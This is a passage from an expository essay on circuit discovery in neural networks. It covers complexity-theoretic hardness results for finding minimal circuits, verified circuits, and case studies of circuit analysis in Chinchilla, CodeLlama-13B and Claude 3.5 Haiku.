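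Every method also has to start again for each new behaviour. A circuit for IOI does not identify the edges for Greater-Than, which needs new prompts, a new metric and another run. Most of the methods also need a corrupted partner for each prompt, and *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that for EAP and EAP-IG these must align with the clean prompts. This is easy when one name replaces another in a template, but much harder for ordinary text. The number of runs grows quickly even for a few behaviours. *Slaying the Hydra* lists 572 separately trained configurations for five tasks on three models.

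None of these methods guarantees finding the smallest circuit that performs the task. Testing every set of attention heads would, but GPT-2 small has 144 heads and therefore about 2 × 10⁴³ sets. For some versions of the problem, there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

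## What complexity theory says about finding the smallest circuit

Complexity theory studies how much computation a problem requires, regardless of the algorithm. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) applied it to the search for circuits in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They proved that, if some widely believed conjectures are true, many natural versions of the search have no efficient algorithm that works on every network.

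Their networks are multi-layer perceptrons, which consist only of layers of neurons, like the MLP blocks of a transformer. A circuit is a set of these neurons run with everything else zero-ablated. It is sufficient when its output C(x) on an input x equals the network's output M(x). Requiring an exact match is stricter than requiring a high faithfulness score.

### Local, global, minimal and minimum

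A toy network from *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), illustrates the different versions of the problem. It has six units and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one of its two arguments is 1.

| Unit | v₁ | v₂ | v₃ | v₄ | v₅ | v₆ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computes | x₂ | x₁ | x₁ | x₁⊕x₂ | x₁⊕x₂ | x₂⊕x₂ = 0 |

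The output combines all six units with ⊕. Any value combined with itself gives 0, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the network outputs x₂.

A local circuit is faithful on a given, finite list of inputs, and a global circuit is faithful on every possible input. For example, the circuit that contains only v₄ is right when x₁ is 0, since v₄ then equals x₂, but it is always wrong when x₁ is 1. An experimenter whose examples all had x₁ = 0 could not tell this circuit from v₁, which is right on all four inputs.

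A circuit is minimal if no smaller set of units inside it is sufficient. It has minimum size if no sufficient circuit anywhere in the network is smaller. The pair v₂ and v₄ is minimal because together they compute x₁⊕x₁⊕x₂ = x₂, and neither unit can do this alone. The pair does not have minimum size, because v₁ computes x₂ by itself.

Adolfi and colleagues mostly study bounded problems, which limit the circuit's size. Given a network, an input and a number u, the task is to find a sufficient circuit with at most u neurons or report that none exists. Without the limit, the whole network would always be a correct answer.

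### How hard the search is

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input, here the size of the network. Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if a polynomial-time algorithm can solve it, and intractable otherwise.

The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. The bounded local problem is in NP because a proposed circuit can be checked by counting its neurons, running it on the input and comparing its output with the network's. Adolfi and colleagues prove that the problem is also NP-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The most famous NP-complete problem is satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables of a logical formula makes the formula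 true.

For the global problem, even checking a proposed circuit is hard. A network with 100 binary inputs has about 10³⁰ possible inputs, and the circuit fails if its output differs from the network's on any of them. The problem is to decide whether there is a circuit that matches the network on every input. Problems of the form "is there an A such that, for every B, some easily checked condition holds?" make up the class Σ₂ᵖ, which contains NP and is probably larger. The bounded global problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it is among the hardest in that class.

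One can translate any NP-complete problem efficiently into SAT, and SAT solvers often work reasonably well in practice, though without a guarantee. Adolfi and colleagues suggest trying this approach for local circuits. The global problem cannot be translated efficiently into SAT unless Σ₂ᵖ and NP are the same class.

The table gives their results for several tasks. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as the NP-complete problems.

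| Task | On given inputs | On all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit of bounded size | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of bounded size | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | open | open |
| Find a bounded set of neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a bounded set of neurons to patch so that the output becomes that of another input | NP-complete | NP-hard |
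| Count the sufficient circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The patching row shows that replacing zeros with activations from real inputs does not make the search tractable.

The last row introduces the class #P, which contains the problems of counting the solutions to an NP problem. The #P-complete problems are the hardest of these. Counting solutions is at least as hard as finding out whether one exists, since the count also shows whether there are any. In the toy network, 16 of the 64 possible sets of units are globally sufficient. Adolfi and colleagues asked whether one could compute such counts for real networks, because a heuristic search is more likely to find a good circuit if there are many. Computing an exact count is infeasible in general, but random sampling could still show whether sufficient circuits are very common.

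### Shallow networks, small circuits and approximate answers

A problem can be hard in general but manageable when some number k is small. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) illustrates this with two graph problems. Vertex Cover is the problem of finding k points that together touch every edge, and Clique is the problem of finding k points that are all joined to one another. A simple method for Vertex Cover explores at most 2ᵏ branches however large the graph is, which is 1,024 branches when k is 10. The simple method for Clique tries every set of k points, and a graph with 1,000 points has about 3 × 10²³ sets of ten.

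Vertex Cover is fixed-parameter tractable, or in the class FPT. This means that some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·nᶜ, where n is the size of the input, c is a constant, and f depends only on k but can grow arbitrarily fast. Clique probably has no such algorithm. A problem is W[1]-hard if it is at least as hard as Clique in this sense.

Adolfi and colleagues prove that the bounded problem is W[1]-hard, locally and globally, when the parameters are the network's depth, its numbers of input and output neurons, its largest weight and bias, and the size and shape of the circuit. Restricting the search to small circuits in shallow networks therefore does not make it tractable, even if the other parameters are also small. Layer width could not be added to this list, because a network with few layers and few neurons in each has few neurons in total, and one could try every set of them.

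Adolfi and colleagues also examined five kinds of algorithm that are not guaranteed to find the smallest circuit, and ruled out all five for the sufficient-circuit problem. Some would guarantee a circuit at most a fixed number of neurons larger than the smallest one, or come within any chosen percentage of the smallest size given more computing time. Others would use chance or fail on a few inputs. These results do not rule out an algorithm that always comes within a fixed factor of the smallest size, such as two. The schemes also relax only the size of the circuit or the reliability of the algorithm, and still require the circuit's output to match the network's exactly. Researchers who look for circuits in language models accept approximate matches, and Adolfi and colleagues list this kind of relaxation as future work.

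### When a circuit passes every test on the data

Adolfi and colleagues use the gap between the local and global problems to help explain what other researchers have called interpretability illusions, in which a simplified description of a model matches it on the test data but fails elsewhere. An algorithm that compares a circuit with the model on a list of examples addresses the local problem, which doesn't require the circuit to match the model on other inputs.

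Simas (2026) measured a gap of this kind in *Less Is Harder Than More*, although the parts removed were inputs to the model, not units inside it. The model, a decision tree, classifies images of digits from sixteen blocks, each with four possible values. Eleven blocks were enough to recover every prediction on 510 held-out images, but fifteen were necessary to do so over all 4.3 billion combinations of values. For each of the four extra blocks, Simas found two inputs that are identical once that block is removed but receive different predictions. Checking all the combinations was possible only because the tree's branches divide them into a manageable number of regions. For a general logic circuit, even checking whether a single input can be removed is intractable.

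Global faithfulness can be too strict a requirement for a circuit because it includes irrelevant inputs, such as the many among those 4.3 billion combinations that look nothing like a digit. Similarly, researchers want the IOI circuit to match GPT-2 small on all sentences of the IOI kind, but they don't expect it to do so on recipes or code. These sentences are more than a finite list but much less than all possible text, and the complexity results do not directly cover this intermediate case. As with global faithfulness, testing a sample can disprove the claim that the circuit is faithful on all of them but cannot prove it.

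### Circuits with one indispensable unit

In a minimal circuit, removing any neuron breaks the behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues propose a much weaker requirement. A quasi-minimal circuit is a sufficient circuit with one known neuron, called the breaking point, whose removal makes it insufficient. The other neurons may or may not be needed. An algorithm can find a quasi-minimal local circuit in polynomial time.

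The method is a binary search. With the units in some fixed order, it searches the circuits that keep only the first six, the first five, and so on down to none. The full network is faithful and the empty circuit normally is not, so somewhere in this sequence removing one more unit must break the circuit. The search finds such a point by testing a circuit halfway along, then continuing with the smaller circuits if it is faithful and the larger ones if it is not.

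In the toy network, with the units in the order v₁ to v₆ and faithfulness judged on all four inputs, the search goes as follows:

1. Test the first three units. They compute x₂⊕x₁⊕x₁ = x₂, which is right, so there is a breaking point among these three.
2. Test v₁ alone. It computes x₂, which is right again.
3. Only the empty circuit is left below this, and it fails. The answer is the circuit v₁, with v₁ as its breaking point.

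Each test halves the range, so a network with a million neurons needs about 20 tests. On a single input, each test is one run of the circuit.

The result depends heavily on the order. If we reverse it, so that the circuits keep v₆ first and v₁ last, the circuits with three, four and five units all fail, and the search returns the entire network, with v₁ as its breaking point. This is a correct answer, even though v₆ always outputs 0 and so has no effect. Quasi-minimality alone therefore guarantees very little about a circuit's size. Adolfi and colleagues note that the search can be biased towards smaller circuits, for example by using information from weights and gradients, but the guarantee remains the same.

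They argue that ACDC, which removes parts one at a time if doing so has a small enough effect, in effect solves this easier problem. ACDC runs in polynomial time, so it is unlikely to solve the NP-hard problems, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. They think this explains both its successes and some common complaints about discovered circuits, including superfluous parts, poor faithfulness on new inputs and results that vary with the settings.

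In the toy network, deleting units one at a time removes v₆ and then stops, whatever the order, because removing any one of the other five units changes the output. Four of those five are still superfluous, but to reach v₁ alone, the algorithm would have to delete v₂ and v₃ together, and v₄ and v₅ together.

The argument applies more loosely to ACDC itself. The small increases in divergence that ACDC allows can add up, so its final circuit may not be faithful in the exact sense that quasi-minimality requires. ACDC also sets no limit on circuit size, so its task is probably closest to finding a minimal circuit of any size, and the table lists the difficulty of that task as open. The hardness proofs therefore show that ACDC cannot be relied on to find the smallest circuit, but they don't settle whether an equally fast algorithm could always find a minimal one.

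### Worst cases and trained networks

All of these hardness results are worst-case results. They rule out an efficient algorithm that succeeds on every perceptron, including those built to encode a difficult puzzle. Training may never produce such networks. SAT is also hard in the worst case, but SAT solvers still work on many practical problems.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that general-purpose heuristics might work well if trained networks have helpful internal structure, such as redundancy. But they argue that worst-case analysis should come first while so little is known about that structure, because it needs no extra assumptions. They also think the experiments so far count against the optimistic view, since existing heuristics often return circuits that are unfaithful or larger than necessary. They add that even if researchers find helpful structure, they would still have to describe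 it precisely before using it to build algorithms with guarantees.

If the appeal to experiments is meant as evidence about the networks, it seems to me the weakest part of this reply. ACDC or EAP may fail only because the heuristic is crude. EAP's errors, for instance, come from its linear estimates, not from NP-completeness. To show that trained networks are hard cases, one would have to find that even good solvers need rapidly growing amounts of time on them.

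It is also unclear how far the results extend to transformers. Adolfi and colleagues say the results are relevant to the search for circuits of individual neurons, since transformers contain MLP blocks. The results are less relevant to circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, because at that level of detail the graph of GPT-2 small has only 158 nodes.

### The conjectures behind the results

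An NP-complete problem is intractable only if P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems in NP have no polynomial-time algorithm. The conjecture was still unproved in December 2026. If it is false, the bounded problems above are tractable, including the global one.

Most theorists believe that SAT has no polynomial-time algorithm, partly because such an algorithm would give one for every problem in NP. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), the theorist Bill Gasarch finds this reason more persuasive than the long record of failed attempts to find one.

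The W[1]-hardness results need a stronger conjecture, FPT ≠ W[1], which says that Clique is not fixed-parameter tractable. One reason to believe it used to be the Exponential Time Hypothesis, or ETH. This concerns 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions on three variables each. ETH says that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case. Bottesch (2018), in *On W[1]-Hardness as Evidence for Intractability*, sets out how the three conjectures are related:

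ETH ⟹ FPT ≠ W[1] ⟹ P ≠ NP

The exponential time hypothesis (ETH) is false. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm for 3-SAT that runs in time 2 to the power O(n·log log n / √log n), apart from a polynomial factor. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

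The refutation removes a reason to believe FPT ≠ W[1] but does not disprove it, because a false premise can imply a true conclusion. The proofs of W[1]-hardness also stand, since they show only that circuit problems are at least as hard as Clique, but there is now less reason to think Clique is intractable. Molter explains that one version of ETH is equivalent to the claim that FPT differs from M[1], a class contained in W[1]. The new algorithms refute that version too, so every problem in M[1] is fixed-parameter tractable. If M[1] equals W[1], Clique would also be fixed-parameter tractable, and the W[1]-hardness results would no longer be evidence that circuit problems are intractable.

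Nobody has shown that the two classes are equal, and Molter still treats FPT ≠ W[1] as the standard assumption of the field. Faster SAT algorithms don't obviously help with Clique, because writing a Clique problem directly as a formula produces so many clauses that even a SAT algorithm much faster than the new ones could take too long. Bottesch describes the remaining intuition for FPT ≠ W[1] as the same one behind P ≠ NP, that there is no known way to replace lucky guesses with an efficient search. But he also gives evidence that FPT ≠ W[1] would be much harder to prove than P ≠ NP. The claim that shallow networks and small circuits do not make the search easier is therefore less secure than it was in 2025, though the NP-completeness results are as secure as before.

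The new algorithms will not help find circuits with a SAT solver either. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the faster of OpenAI's two versions is exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

### Circuits with formal guarantees

Hadad and colleagues try to prove that a circuit is faithful over a continuous region of inputs, a problem between the local and global ones. They use neural network verifiers, which are programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within given limits over a range of inputs.

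Their first guarantee covers small changes to the input. Choose some example inputs x₁, …, x_k and draw a ball of radius ε around each. The circuit C is input-robust if, for every point z in any of these balls,

‖ C(z) − M(z) ‖ ≤ δ

where δ is the permitted difference and the units outside the circuit stay at fixed values. A verifier normally examines one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues join a copy of the circuit to the full model, give both the same input, and ask the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs.

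The second guarantee concerns the values used for patching. The example input stays fixed, while the units outside the circuit are set to the values they have in the full model on any one input from a chosen region. The circuit is patching-robust if the output stays within δ for all such values. This test is much stronger than ablation with an average or with values from a few sampled inputs, because it covers infinitely many replacements. A single extended query can certify both guarantees together.

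Hadad and colleagues ran their experiments on image models that are common test cases for verifiers, using α-β-CROWN, a leading verifier. Circuits chosen by comparing outputs on sampled inputs stopped being faithful under even infinitesimal changes, while the new method produced circuits with certified robustness. The guarantees hold only within the chosen regions, and the experiments did not include language models. For text, a ball around a word's embedding consists almost entirely of points that correspond to no word, so a proof about the ball might have little bearing on other sentences.

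They also sort minimality into four grades, from quasi-minimal to minimum size. One of the grades in between is local minimality, where removing any single unit breaks the circuit, although removing several together may not. (The word "local" has nothing to do with local faithfulness here.) The five units left after one-at-a-time deletion in the toy network are an example. Reaching a higher grade requires more checks:

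| Method | Result | Checks for n units | For 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | quasi-minimal | about log₂ n | about 10 |
| One pass of one-at-a-time deletion | passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 1,000 |
| Repeated passes until nothing more can go | locally minimal | up to about n² | up to about a million |

Each check can take a lot of computation when it is a formal proof instead of a few runs of the model. For one of the language models in the previous section, which has 229,376 neurons, finding a quasi-minimal circuit would take only about 18 checks, but finding a locally minimal one could take around 50 billion.

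Local minimality is much more useful if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding units to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Suppose a circuit stays faithful after several units are removed. By monotonicity, it would also stay faithful if all but one of them were put back, so that one unit could have been removed alone. A locally minimal circuit has no such unit, so it is also minimal in the full sense that no set of its units can be removed without making it unfaithful.

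Faithfulness is not monotonic in the toy network, since v₁ is faithful but v₁ and v₂ together are not. It is also not monotonic for IOI in GPT-2 small when judged by average logit difference. The 13-head version of the circuit came closer to the full model than the 26-head circuit that contains it, so for some choices of permitted difference, the smaller circuit would be faithful and the larger one would not.

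## Circuits in large models and the work of interpreting them

A circuit search returns a list of components or edges. To explain the behaviour, someone has to work out what each part does, as Wang and colleagues did for the 26 heads of the IOI circuit. Search algorithms now run on models a hundred times the size of GPT-2 small, but people still do most of the interpreting by hand.

### Multiple-choice questions in Chinchilla

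In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried the manual methods on Chinchilla, Google DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model. The model had to answer questions from MMLU, a benchmark of about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on subjects from biology to accounting. Each prompt lists four answers labelled A to D and ends where the model should give a letter.

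To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to identify the right answer and then produce its letter. Lieberum and colleagues studied only the second step, which smaller models of the same family can't do. A version with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, but reached 32% when scored on the text of the answers. The large model scored 68% on letters and 65% on text. Researchers studying the smaller models would not have found a circuit for producing the right letter.

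Chinchilla has 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP blocks. Since the final residual stream is a sum of their outputs, Lieberum and colleagues could calculate each component's direct effect on the logits without any patching. For a component with output f, the net effect on the right letter is

net effect = (w_right·f)/r − average over A, B, C, D of (w·f)/r

where w is the row of the output matrix for a letter and r is the factor by which the last normalisation step divides the stream. Subtracting the average removes components that raise all four letters equally. One run per prompt gives this number for every component. Averaged over 128 prompts, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLP blocks) supplied 80% of the total positive effect. As a check, the researchers copied the outputs of all 45 from a prompt with one correct letter into a run on another prompt. This recovered most of the model's accuracy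 on the first prompt's answer.

They then sorted the 32 heads by where they attend, though they warn that the groups have no sharp boundaries. Some heads attend about equally to all four letters, and some attend mostly to one fixed letter. Others, late in the network, seem to amplify information already at the last position. The most interesting group, the Correct Letter heads, attend from the last position to the label of the right answer and copy that letter to the output.

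Correct Letter heads have to find the right label, but a transformer reads from left to right, so the position of "(B)" contains no information about the answer text after it. Lieberum and colleagues found other heads, which they call content gatherers, that attend to the text of the right answer and carry information about it to the last position. There it shapes the query of the Correct Letter heads, which then matches the key of the right label. The researchers could not rule out that a head also works partly by elimination, since a label can carry information about the answers before it.

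The researchers also studied what the queries and keys represent by compressing both to three dimensions for each head, which lost no performance on ordinary questions. In this space, the keys of the four labels sit roughly at the corners of a tetrahedron, and the query points towards the corner for the right answer. This suggested that the heads represent "first item in the list", "second item" and so on. If so, the compressed version should also work when the labels change.

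It did so only in part. Changing the punctuation between answers or deleting the introductory sentence made no significant difference. When the labels were random capital letters such as O, E, B and P, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the log-probability of the right letter. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the Correct Letter heads did not seem to contribute at all. Lieberum and colleagues conclude that the heads use a feature for position in a list that is partly general and partly tied to the letters A to D. They describe a head in a few lines of pseudocode, but they regard the variable names as only approximately right and expect the discrepancy to matter for unusual labels such as 1, 2, C and D.

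Much of the circuit remained unexplained. The study did not cover how Chinchilla knows which answer is right. It treated MLP blocks as single units, and most of these blocks strongly favoured one or two letters. Several links in the proposed circuit diagram were hypotheses. The researchers also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects when patched. Finding the output components of a 70-billion-parameter model was fairly easy, but a detailed study of one group of heads produced an account that only partly carried over to new labels.

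### A thousand edges in CodeLlama

Bhaskar and colleagues used Edge Pruning to find two circuits in CodeLlama-13B that evaluate logical expressions such as "((not False) and False) or (False and True)". They found one using prompts with an instruction to evaluate the expression, and the other using prompts with three solved examples instead (few-shot prompting). They tested each circuit on both kinds of prompt to see whether the model uses the same mechanism in both cases.

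| Circuit | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
| Found with instruction | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Found with examples | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

The shared edges make up 62.7% of the smaller circuit, and on their own they do much better than guessing, which would be right about half the time. Bhaskar and colleagues infer that one mechanism accounts for much of the performance on both kinds of prompt. The overlap is lower by the Jaccard index, at 35%, because it counts the 653 shared edges as a fraction of the 1,852 that appear in either circuit. Each circuit also loses accuracy on the other kind of prompt, so the mechanisms are probably not identical.

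Both circuits contain less than 0.04% of the model's edges, but how hard they are to understand depends on the number of edges, not the percentage. The larger circuit has more than twenty times as many edges as the 68-edge Greater-Than circuit in GPT-2 small.

Bhaskar and colleagues interpreted only two heads of the larger circuit. In an expression "a and b", head 8.16 attends from "and" to the token before it. Head 10.24 attends from b to "and", where it reads what head 8.16 wrote. Head 10.24 can therefore bring information about a and the operator to the position of b, which suggests that the two heads help compute the value of the expression.

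The same attention pattern appears when *a* is a long expression in brackets. Bhaskar and colleagues conjecture that the model assigns a tentative value to the bracketed part, continues with the rest, and checks that value later. The model could then do in parallel what a person would do in sequence. They did not test this conjecture, which they say would require careful interventions. They leave a full description of the two circuits to future work and note that circuits with hundreds of edges remain hard to interpret, even after a search has removed nearly everything else.

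### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers at Anthropic tried to make interpretation easier by using features as the units of circuits. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Anthropic has not published the model's size. The tasks studied ranged from recalling facts and adding numbers to writing rhymes and refusing harmful requests.

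The method starts by training a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder stands in for one MLP block. In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

a_k = JumpReLU(W_enc,k · x_k)

ŷ_l = Σ W_dec,k→l · a_k, summed over all layers k ≤ l

Here x_k is the residual stream at layer k, a_k lists the activations of that layer's features, and ŷ_l is the estimate of the MLP output at layer l. JumpReLU sets every activation below a threshold to zero. Training penalises the error in ŷ, and it also penalises the activity of the features so that only a few are active at once. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active on an average token.

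Letting features write to many layers shortens the causal chains that people have to read. On a prompt about capital cities, ordinary transcoders produced a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output for this prompt fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter graph may be less accurate, however. In the longer graph, features for Copenhagen and Denmark strengthened each other from layer to layer, and the shorter graph leaves this out even if the model really works that way.

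#### From a prompt to a readable graph

Putting the transcoder in place of all the MLP blocks gives what Ameisen and colleagues call a replacement model. It is a rough copy. For an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts, which excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore build a corrected version for each prompt that they want to study:

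1. They add error nodes, which supply the difference between each real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. Nobody can interpret these nodes, and the graph does not show what causes them.
2. They freeze the attention patterns, along with the scaling factors in the normalisation steps, at the values from the original model's run.

The corrected version reproduces the original output exactly. Since the correction guarantees this match, it provides no evidence that the two models work in the same way. What the researchers gain is simplicity. With attention and scaling fixed, each feature's input is just a sum over earlier nodes, and the edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

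A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) measures how strongly t responds to it on this prompt. If s has an activation of 2 and w is 0.5, the edge adds 1 to the input of t. The features, error nodes, input tokens and likely output tokens, joined by these edges, form an attribution graph.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the absolute value of every edge weight and rescales the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. It then adds up the influence along paths of every length:

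B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Here, A is the matrix of rescaled weights and I is the identity matrix. For example, a path through two edges with weights 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2. With the default settings, the algorithm keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then most of the edges between them. This leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges.

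Ameisen and colleagues chose these settings by hand and call them arbitrary. They show the effect on a prompt for the 18-layer model to complete an acronym. The last column gives their score for how much of the important nodes' input comes from features still in the graph.

| Share of influence to keep | Nodes left | Input explained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
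| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs are much larger than this, with hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The researchers then read the graph in an interactive viewer, label the features by looking at texts that activate them, and group related features into "supernodes". In one prompt, three features respond to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. The researchers group them into one supernode because only the word's first letter, D, matters for the acronym.

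#### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In a simple example, Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might have memorised the link between the two cities, or it might first identify the state as Texas. After grouping features, Lindsey and colleagues found a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features and on to features that promote the word "Austin". A second path ran from "capital" through features for naming a capital. "Dallas" also connected directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

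They tested this account in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left those for naming a capital largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the memorised link alone would not be expected to produce the capital of California. However, the tests are coarse because they change whole supernodes at once, usually at the layer where the effect is largest, whereas the graph makes predictions about individual features and edges.

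#### How often it works, and how long it takes

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They report that when the method works, a trained reader can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Confirming it with experiments can take longer. In its summary of the work, Anthropic estimates a few hours of effort per prompt, even for prompts of only tens of words. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, a success rate of one in four means four to eight hours of reading for each prompt explained, before any confirmation. The published cases are all successes, and Lindsey and colleagues say that even in these, their descriptions capture only a small fraction of the mechanism.

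One common reason for failure is that the frozen attention patterns hide how the model computed where to attend. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about the year in which the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. Lieberum and colleagues' older analysis of Chinchilla's heads explained more on this kind of task because it looked directly at the queries and keys that set the attention.

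Error nodes can also dominate a graph. When someone asked Haiku for malware in deliberately scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Inactive features cause another difficulty. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer a question. These are on by default, and familiar names suppress them. A graph of active features omits them once they are suppressed, even though suppressing them allows the model to answer.

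The predictions also become less reliable across more layers. Ameisen and colleagues changed activations in both the original model and the corrected replacement, then compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The differences grew considerably over further layers.

#### Why people still do the grouping

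Each attribution graph covers a single prompt, while the IOI circuit covers a whole class of sentences. Graphs for many prompts could be combined through the features they share, but there may be no feature common to all of them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve, because the transcoder had split the general idea of saying "during" into many narrower features. Larger transcoders tend to split features more finely. A smaller one would have more general features but would capture less of what the model computes.

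Supernodes are a way around this problem, but making them takes a lot of work and probably loses information. The researchers tried to automate the grouping by clustering features based on their outputs or their connections to other nodes, but none of these methods could produce all the groupings they needed. They sometimes started from automatically generated feature labels, but generally found human labels more reliable.

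Human labels can also be wrong. In their study of addition, the researchers thought a feature represented any sum ending in 5, when it actually represented a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. They could correct the label because there are only 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so they could plot the feature's activity on every pair. Researchers can't check a feature that seems to represent harmful requests on every possible input, so labeling errors are probably more common for such features and harder to notice.

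The method requires a lot of computation, but most of it happens at the start. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder on one H100 would take about 210 hours for two million features on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, and about 3,844 hours for five million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. The second figure is more than three times what Edge Pruning needed for each circuit in CodeLlama-13B. The same transcoder can then be used for every prompt, although people still have to interpret each graph separately.

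### Fewer autoencoders in Gemma 2 9B

Sparse feature circuits are a related approach that uses features from sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders. In the original design, each layer needs three autoencoders, one each for attention, the MLP block and the residual stream. This design worked for Gemma 2 2B, but a model with 80 layers would need 240 autoencoders.

To find circuits in a model as large as Gemma 2 9B, researchers placed only four autoencoders on the residual stream, about ten layers apart. The stream at any layer contains everything that later layers receive, so a few autoencoders can capture the information a task depends on. The researchers then trained a mask over the autoencoders' features, much as Edge Pruning trains one over edges. One resulting circuit kept 95% of the model's performance with fewer than 20 features.

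People can interpret a circuit of that size. In one task, the model had to predict what a short Python program would print when looking up a name in a dictionary, a table of names and values. The circuit relied on features that detect repeated tokens. If the name had occurred before, the model gave the stored value, and if not, it predicted an error message. The researchers reasoned that the model would fail to predict the error if a name missing from the dictionary appeared elsewhere in the program, and a prompt built this way produced that mistake. This is a useful test of the account because nobody had built the mistake into the data.

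The circuit is simple partly because it shows which information is present at four points in the network but not how the layers in between compute it. The experiments also used prompts built from templates, in which each position always has the same role.

### Automation and model size

Anthropic released tools in 2025 that compute attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI and other organisations have replicated and extended the method through Neuronpedia, a website for exploring and sharing such results. The software builds and prunes the graph, and the user does the labelling and grouping. Anthropic expects that scaling up to the thousands of words in a modern model's chain of reasoning will require better methods and perhaps help from AI in interpreting the graphs.

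Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026) report in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* that they automated the grouping of features and applied it to models with up to 70 billion parameters. Their method clusters the features of an attribution graph by how strongly they are connected, then uses a second neural network to predict which clusters belong to the circuit. For addition modulo 113 in Llama-70B, they report a circuit with 347 nodes and 8,923 edges that preserves 82% of the model's performance.

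There are good reasons not to rely on this result. The 82% is the circuit's accuracy divided by the full model's, which the paper never gives. If a model can barely do modular addition, as seems likely for the GPT-2 models in the same comparison, a circuit that preserves its performance can barely do it either. The paper also reports an exhaustive search of GPT-2 small in four hours, although there are about 2 × 10⁴³ possible sets of its attention heads alone. One table gives the time for the 70-billion-parameter model as 28,400 seconds, or about eight hours, and another gives it as 28.4 hours. The hierarchy is supposed to make the search efficient, but in the paper's own measurements, removing it cuts the running time by 70%.

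Even if the figures were sound, the circuits leave out how attention patterns form, and the prediction network has to learn from circuits that people or exhaustive searches have already identified. Uddin and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that 8,923 edges may be too many for people to interpret.

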